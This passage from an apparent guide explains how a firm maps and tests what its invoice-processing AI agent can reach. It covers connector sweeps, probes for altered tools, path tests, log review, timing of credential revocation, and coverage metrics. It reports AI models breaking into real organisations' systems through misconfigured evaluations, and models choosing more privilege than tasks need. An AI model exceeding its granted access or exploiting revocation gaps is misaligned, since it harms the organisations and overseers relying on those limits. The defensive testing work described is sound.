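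A sweep finds changes that no hash covers, such as a payroll file back in the Finance folder or a new job that reads the supplier spreadsheet. A change goes unnoticed for at most the interval between sweeps and, as with renewals, for half that time on average. Bharti estimates that sweeping the whole registry weekly takes about 2,700 checks a day, compared with 39 for re-checking only changed descriptions. The difference hardly matters for a firm with four connectors, or even 40.

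The sweep has to read the live service, not a stored copy. Bharti found that 747 of a registry scanner's 18,543 current verdicts applied to descriptions that were no longer published. About half of the 747 had been wrong from the start because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry.

Probes are the only one of the four that can catch a change in behaviour under an unchanged definition. The firm sends recorded requests and compares the answers with trusted ones. If a tool now behaves differently on a fraction φ of inputs, the chance that at least one of m random probes hits the difference is

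1 − (1 − φ)^m.

If a tool differs on one input in twenty, 32 probes have an 81 percent chance of including at least one such input, and 64 have a 96 percent chance. But the check also has to tolerate some normal variation. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a change on one input in twenty was too small for the strictest threshold their theory allowed, and it went undetected on 14 of 22 tools.

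The same team tried probes with a working agent on 16 tasks, after replacing some of its tools with altered ones. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without the probes and in 9 with them. The remaining errors came from two tools whose differences no probe could reach. The agent had a perfect task completion score throughout, so a firm that watched only for failed tasks would have missed the wrong values.

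Probes are also unsuitable for some tools. Testing "create draft payment" creates draft payments, so the invoice firm would need a test copy of the accounting system. A tool that secretly forwards each invoice to a stranger while returning the correct amount would pass every probe.

A closed list stops the number of pairs from growing and requires someone to decide on each new connector. The list has to identify each connector by more than its name. Bharti recorded 764 names that disappeared from the registry and came back, with 778 returns in total. Most returned unchanged, probably after a technical fault, but 43 of the returns had a different entry, and an approval that covered only the name would still have applied to those.

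The invoice firm can combine these methods. It can close the list, so that any fifth connector needs Doyle's approval and a new trace, and have Shah's nightly program compare the tool definitions and hosts with the approved ones. When something differs, Shah can explain what the new version can do, and Hughes can judge whether the mandate covers it. The same program can search files added to the Finance folder that day for passwords and salary data. The tracer can check groups, roles and scheduled jobs once a month, so that a new path like the one to the supplier list would last about 30 days at most. Probes are probably worth running only for a tool whose answers feed directly into a payment, such as one that reads the amount from an invoice.

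## Checking the map against what the agent can and does do

Shah's nightly program reports changes since the last trace, but it can't find a mistake that was on the map from the start. To find one, somebody has to compare the map with the services themselves. It makes sense to try the paths first, then read the logs of the most sensitive systems, then revoke a grant and time how long access lasts. Revocation comes last because the first two checks may add entries to the map, and the tester needs them all to know what a revocation has to cut off.

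Suppose Shah moves the payroll file, the password file and the supplier spreadsheet out of the Finance folder on 18 March. The tracer draws version 2 of the map, which contains only the three systems that the invoice assistant reaches directly. Doyle has not yet approved the team chat.

### Trying the paths

The tester sets up a second account with the same grants as svc-invoice, along with a second accounting key, and places marker files inside and outside the mapped area. Each marker file contains a unique phrase and no real data. The tester then calls the services directly, without the language model, because a model's refusal to open the board's papers would show only that it declined on that occasion.

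| Test | Expected from version 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read a marker email in the invoices mailbox | Works | Works |
| Read a marker email in the payroll clerk's mailbox | Refused | Refused |
| Create, change and delete a marker file in the Finance folder | Works | Works |
| Open a marker file in the board's folder | Refused | Refused |
| Edit an invented supplier's record with the accounting key | Refused | Refused |
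| Save a spreadsheet with an invented supplier in the Finance folder | No effect on the supplier list | The supplier is on the list the next morning |

The last result means version 2 is wrong. Shah pointed the nightly job at the spreadsheet's new location, but the job still looks in the old one, so the assistant can still change bank details. The clerks have also stopped confirming changed account numbers by phone, because the record required this only until Shah moved the files. Testing only the mapped paths would have missed the problem.

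Jarmak recommends testing both that permitted actions succeed and that the service itself, not the agent, refuses prohibited ones. If an agent gets extra permission for one task, that task should succeed and similar but more destructive actions should still fail. Passing results apply only to the configuration tested, so the tester repeats the tests after any change to a role, scope, delegation or tool.

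Nobody can try every unmapped path, but small variations on a permitted action are a good place to start. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to measure how much unneeded permission remains open in the controls between an agent and its tools. In one task, an agent has to raise a rent payment to 1,200. Ajar checks whether each control would allow that change, and also whether it would allow 0, 0.01 and "12000.0" entered as text. Progent, one of the controls, allowed all four. The invoice firm could try drafting a payment of zero, one of £1 million and one to a supplier that isn't on the list.

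A path may be open even though everyone involved believes it is closed. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations because misconfigured evaluations gave the models internet access they had been told they didn't have. A tester can look for this kind of gap by trying to open an outside web page from the machine where the agent runs.

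### Working back from the logs

Trying paths tests only the agents that somebody has mapped. To find the others, the tester starts with the systems where damage would be worst and identifies what has been using them.

At the invoice firm, one of these is the accounting system. The tester takes a full month of its access log, to include the month-end work, and lists every account and key that appears. The tester then removes those that only people use and looks for a grant record for each of the rest. Suppose three remain: the assistant's key, the nightly job's account and a key called "reports-api". The purchasing team created that key in January for an agent that summarises spending, and the agent has no record, owner or expiry.

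Unsanctioned agents seem to be common. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 54 percent of organisations reported having between one and 100 of them. Only 8 percent of respondents said their agents never exceed their intended permissions.

An agent's actions can also be logged under another account. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 68 percent of organisations can't clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. Where agents work under employees' accounts, the tester has to ask those employees what they have connected, or look for an application ID beside the user's name. Indirect reach is harder to see. If the assistant changes a bank account number in the spreadsheet, the change appears in the accounting log under the nightly job. The tester also has to find out where each automated account's data comes from.

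Logs record what an agent used, which may be much less than it could use. Suppose the administrator had left the organisation-wide Mail.Read in place, but the assistant's software opened only the invoices mailbox. A year of logs would show access to that one mailbox, although the grant covered 200.

Sharma and colleagues identify the same weakness in security tests that count successful attacks. If the model never attempts the attacker's action, the attack fails and the control passes, even if it would have allowed the action. A log entry can therefore prove that a path exists, but a path with no entry may still be open. Some services also keep entries for only a few weeks or don't log reads at all.

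### Revoking a grant and timing it

The tester revokes the duplicate account's access and keeps making requests until they fail consistently, not just once. Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* describes ten trials by the security company Aikido. In each, the testers deleted a Google API key and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes.

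The deleted keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79 percent of requests succeeded in one trial and 5 percent in another. In the second trial, a tester who sent only one request would very likely have been refused and might have recorded the key as disabled. Google service account keys stopped working in about five seconds, so the delay depends on the type of credential. Google at first declined to change the delay, but in May 2026 it reopened the report as an urgent bug, so the delay may now be shorter.

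A refused request is stronger evidence that access has ended than a message confirming the revocation. For *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a system in which eight gateways decided whether agents could use their tools. Two receivers each passed revocation notices to four of the gateways. When the team cut one receiver off from its gateways, that receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, but the gateways never got it, and 112 of 225 test calls went on to write a file or a database row. The team had assigned exactly 112 calls to those gateways, so the proportion doesn't estimate how often revocation fails in real systems.

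Up to the point where the receivers stored the notice, this run looked the same as one in which the revocation had worked everywhere. A monitor that stops there cannot distinguish the two runs, so the tester has to check whether the gateways refuse requests and whether any file or record still changes.

Revoking a credential may also leave behind things the agent created with it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token may already have produced another token, started a lasting job or authorised an operation that won't check the token again before it finishes. According to *ResidualAuth* (2026), the OAuth Token Exchange standard doesn't require a lasting link between the original token and the new one. Vault, which issues and stores credentials, normally revokes a token's "child" tokens along with it, but it also has "orphan" tokens with no parent.

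At the invoice firm, the tester first uses the duplicate key to create a draft payment. At 2 pm Hughes disables the duplicate account and deletes the key. Suppose the last successful attempt to create a draft is at 2.01 pm and the last successful file request is at 3.12 pm. File access has then lasted 72 minutes after the shutdown, but the firm should still plan for the full 90 minutes a Microsoft token can last. The first draft payment is also still waiting, and a clerk could release it, which confirms that the clerks need the grant record's instruction to stop releasing the assistant's drafts.

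### Coverage and accuracy

Two percentages summarise the first two checks. The invoice assistant's map is too short for this, because one wrong entry in five would change the result by 20 points. Suppose the firm combines the maps of all its agents. According to the logs, the agents used 50 resources, and 46 of them (92%) were on the combined map. The tester tried 60 mapped paths, and 48 (80%) worked.

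Coverage = logged resources on the map ÷ all logged resources = 46 ÷ 50 = 92%

Accuracy = mapped paths that worked ÷ mapped paths tried = 48 ÷ 60 = 80%

The map therefore covered 92 percent of observed use, and 80 percent of the paths tried worked. The tester traces the four missing resources immediately, because agents are already using them. The tester also finds out why the other 12 paths failed before anyone deletes them from the map. A path that failed because a password had expired will work again if someone renews the password, and the test may have been faulty.

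Either measure is easy to manipulate on its own. A map would have 100 percent coverage if it listed everything in the firm, and could have 100 percent accuracy if it listed only a few obvious grants. Sharma and colleagues report two scores for a similar reason, since a control can leave no unneeded permission open by refusing everything, or avoid ever blocking necessary work by allowing everything.

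If the 60 paths were a random sample from a much longer map, the accuracy of the whole map could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 88 percent. The coverage figure has a more serious limit because it leaves out resources that the agents could reach but never used. If the agents could reach 200 resources, the 48 working paths would cover at most 24 percent of them, while the coverage of observed use would still be 92 percent.

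Weighting the resources can also change the coverage figure. Ajar gives an unneeded action a weight of 1 if it is a harmless, reversible read, and 27 if it is irreversible and affects money or another person. Suppose one of the four missing resources has a weight of 27 and the other 49 logged resources have a weight of 1. Weighted coverage is then 46 ÷ 76, or 61 percent.

### Permissions granted and permissions used

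In the largest recent count of unused permissions, the security companies Oso and Cyera examined 90 days of activity by 2.4 million human workers, who held 3.6 billion permissions in total. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) concludes that workers use less than 4 percent of their access. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) instead reports that only 4 in 100 workers did anything in most applications, and that those who did used 17 percent of their permissions.

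The 4 percent in each headline refers to something different. If every worker held the same number of permissions, Cyera's figures would imply that workers used about 0.7 percent of the total (0.04 × 0.17), which is compatible with "less than 4 percent". Both companies sell products for controlling access, but their data does support the modest conclusion that an agent given an employee's account will probably receive far more access than the employee uses.

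The size of the gap also depends on the unit counted. Oso counts a permission as used if the worker exercises it even once, however many records it covers. By that measure, an assistant that has organisation-wide Mail.Read but opens only the invoices mailbox uses 100 percent of its mail permission. If mailboxes are counted instead, it uses 1 of 200, or 0.5 percent. The second figure is much more useful on a reach map.

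For agents, Ajar comes closer to measuring the gap between what controls allow and what tasks need. Sharma and colleagues tested five controls on 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. A simple rule that allowed each task's tools by name, without limiting what the agent did with them, left open 36 percent of the unneeded actions, weighted by harm. The five controls in their standard settings left open 8 to 30 percent. These are benchmark results, and the benchmark's own checks confirmed only 27 percent of the labels that marked actions as needed or unneeded. The other labels came from Ajar's rules for constructing the tests.

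An unused permission may still be necessary. The invoice assistant might need last year's ledger only at the end of the financial year, which a 90-day count could miss. The owner should therefore ask about an unused permission before removing it, and remove it only if nobody can name a task that needs it.

### Whether a fixed map can describe an agent

An agent chooses its tools as it works, so its behaviour affects its reach, and one could argue that no fixed map can capture that reach. *FORTIS* (2026) tests whether models, with no attacker present, choose the least capability a task requires, and concludes that current frontier models generally tend to choose more than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) examines the same choice in eleven models by offering three standard tools that can complete each task alongside three with higher privileges.

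But a model can use the more powerful tool only if someone has made it available, and the reach map records that limit regardless of which tool the model would choose.

The objection is right that a map can't replace a check on each action. Surapani and colleagues argue that this check has to combine two graphs, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where information came from. The firm can map in advance that strangers can write to the invoices mailbox, but it can't tell whether a particular payment request came from a stranger's email until the assistant acts on it.

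The objection is strongest where a language model helps set the limit. AC4A, for example, is a control that uses a model to write its access policy. In Ajar's rent task, it allowed the correct payment and all three wrong ones with Sonnet-5, but refused all four with Haiku-4.5. The tracer should treat such a control like a human approval, marking it on the map and continuing to trace beyond it.

### Network routes

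A map built from accounts and permissions can miss what the agent's machine can contact over the network. This argument comes largely from companies that sell network controls. Zentera's *AI Agent Blast Radius* argues that permission maps measure exposure within the permission system, the same system whose failure the firm is preparing for. If a permission check fails, everything behind it is open, but an agent with no network route to a database can't contact it directly. An opinion article in ITWeb similarly recommends limiting each AI service to the applications, ports and destinations it needs.

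Zentera acknowledges that neither kind of limit replaces the other. The invoice firm's mail service is on the internet, so a barrier around the assistant's machine wouldn't stop someone who used stolen credentials from another machine.

Still, the objection is right about an omission. A search that starts only from credentials would miss a database that accepts any connection from inside the office, because there is no grant to list. The tracer can add a "can connect to" edge to the map and test it with a probe, a small program that tries to contact other systems from the agent's machine. Zentera also recommends listing any service that two separate projects share, such as a chat platform or a ticket system, because information can cross between the projects through it.

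### The cost of upkeep

Connectors change often, so someone has to keep checking the map, which may not be worth the effort. In the survey of 228 professionals that Help Net Security covered, setting up authentication and credentials for a typical agent took one to ten days of engineering time at 43 percent of organisations. Another 32 percent were unsure how long it took. Mapping what the agent can reach takes additional time.

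Evidence of the savings is weak. InfoQ (2026) reports a survey of 205 security and platform leaders by Teleport, which sells identity software. Organisations that gave AI broad permissions reported an incident rate of 76 percent, while 59 percent of all respondents had experienced or strongly suspected an AI-related incident. These organisations may also have more agents or use them for riskier work. The survey compares permissions, so it can't show whether keeping a map prevents incidents.

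A firm can at least calculate how much a map must reduce risk to justify its cost. Suppose the assistant's map takes 20 hours a year at £50 an hour, or £1,000, and the main danger is one diverted payment of £48,000. The map pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by about 2 percentage points (£1,000 ÷ £48,000), which seems plausible for an agent that can alter bank details. If the worst outcome were £500 of confusion over meeting rooms, the same map could never pay for itself. The objection therefore applies to fully mapping every agent, but not to mapping those that can do serious damage.

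### Agents that see too little

Mapping tends to lead to narrower permissions, which can leave an agent working from incomplete information. Jarmak's evidence for this is one organisation's account of its own agents. Sharma and colleagues test it more broadly by comparing how many tasks agents completed with and without each control. In these runs, Sonnet-5 made or helped make the control's decisions.

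| Control | Unneeded actions left open, weighted by harm | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | 92.4% | 89.0% |

AC4A's restrictions lowered task performance by 35 percentage points here, and by 46 with the smaller Haiku-4.5. But tighter controls did not consistently lower it more. Progent left slightly less open than AC4A without reducing performance. A rule written from the benchmark's own answers left only 0.2 percent open and still allowed 91 percent of the necessary actions in an average task. A firm doesn't have such answers for its own work, so it should check whether an agent still completes its tasks after each reduction in access.

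The objection is another reason to set read and write access separately. In Jarmak's example, an agent investigating a failed software release can read the logs, the configuration and the running version, but can't change any of them. If it concludes the team should return to an earlier version, it names the service, the version and the expected effect, and needs approval for that one operation.
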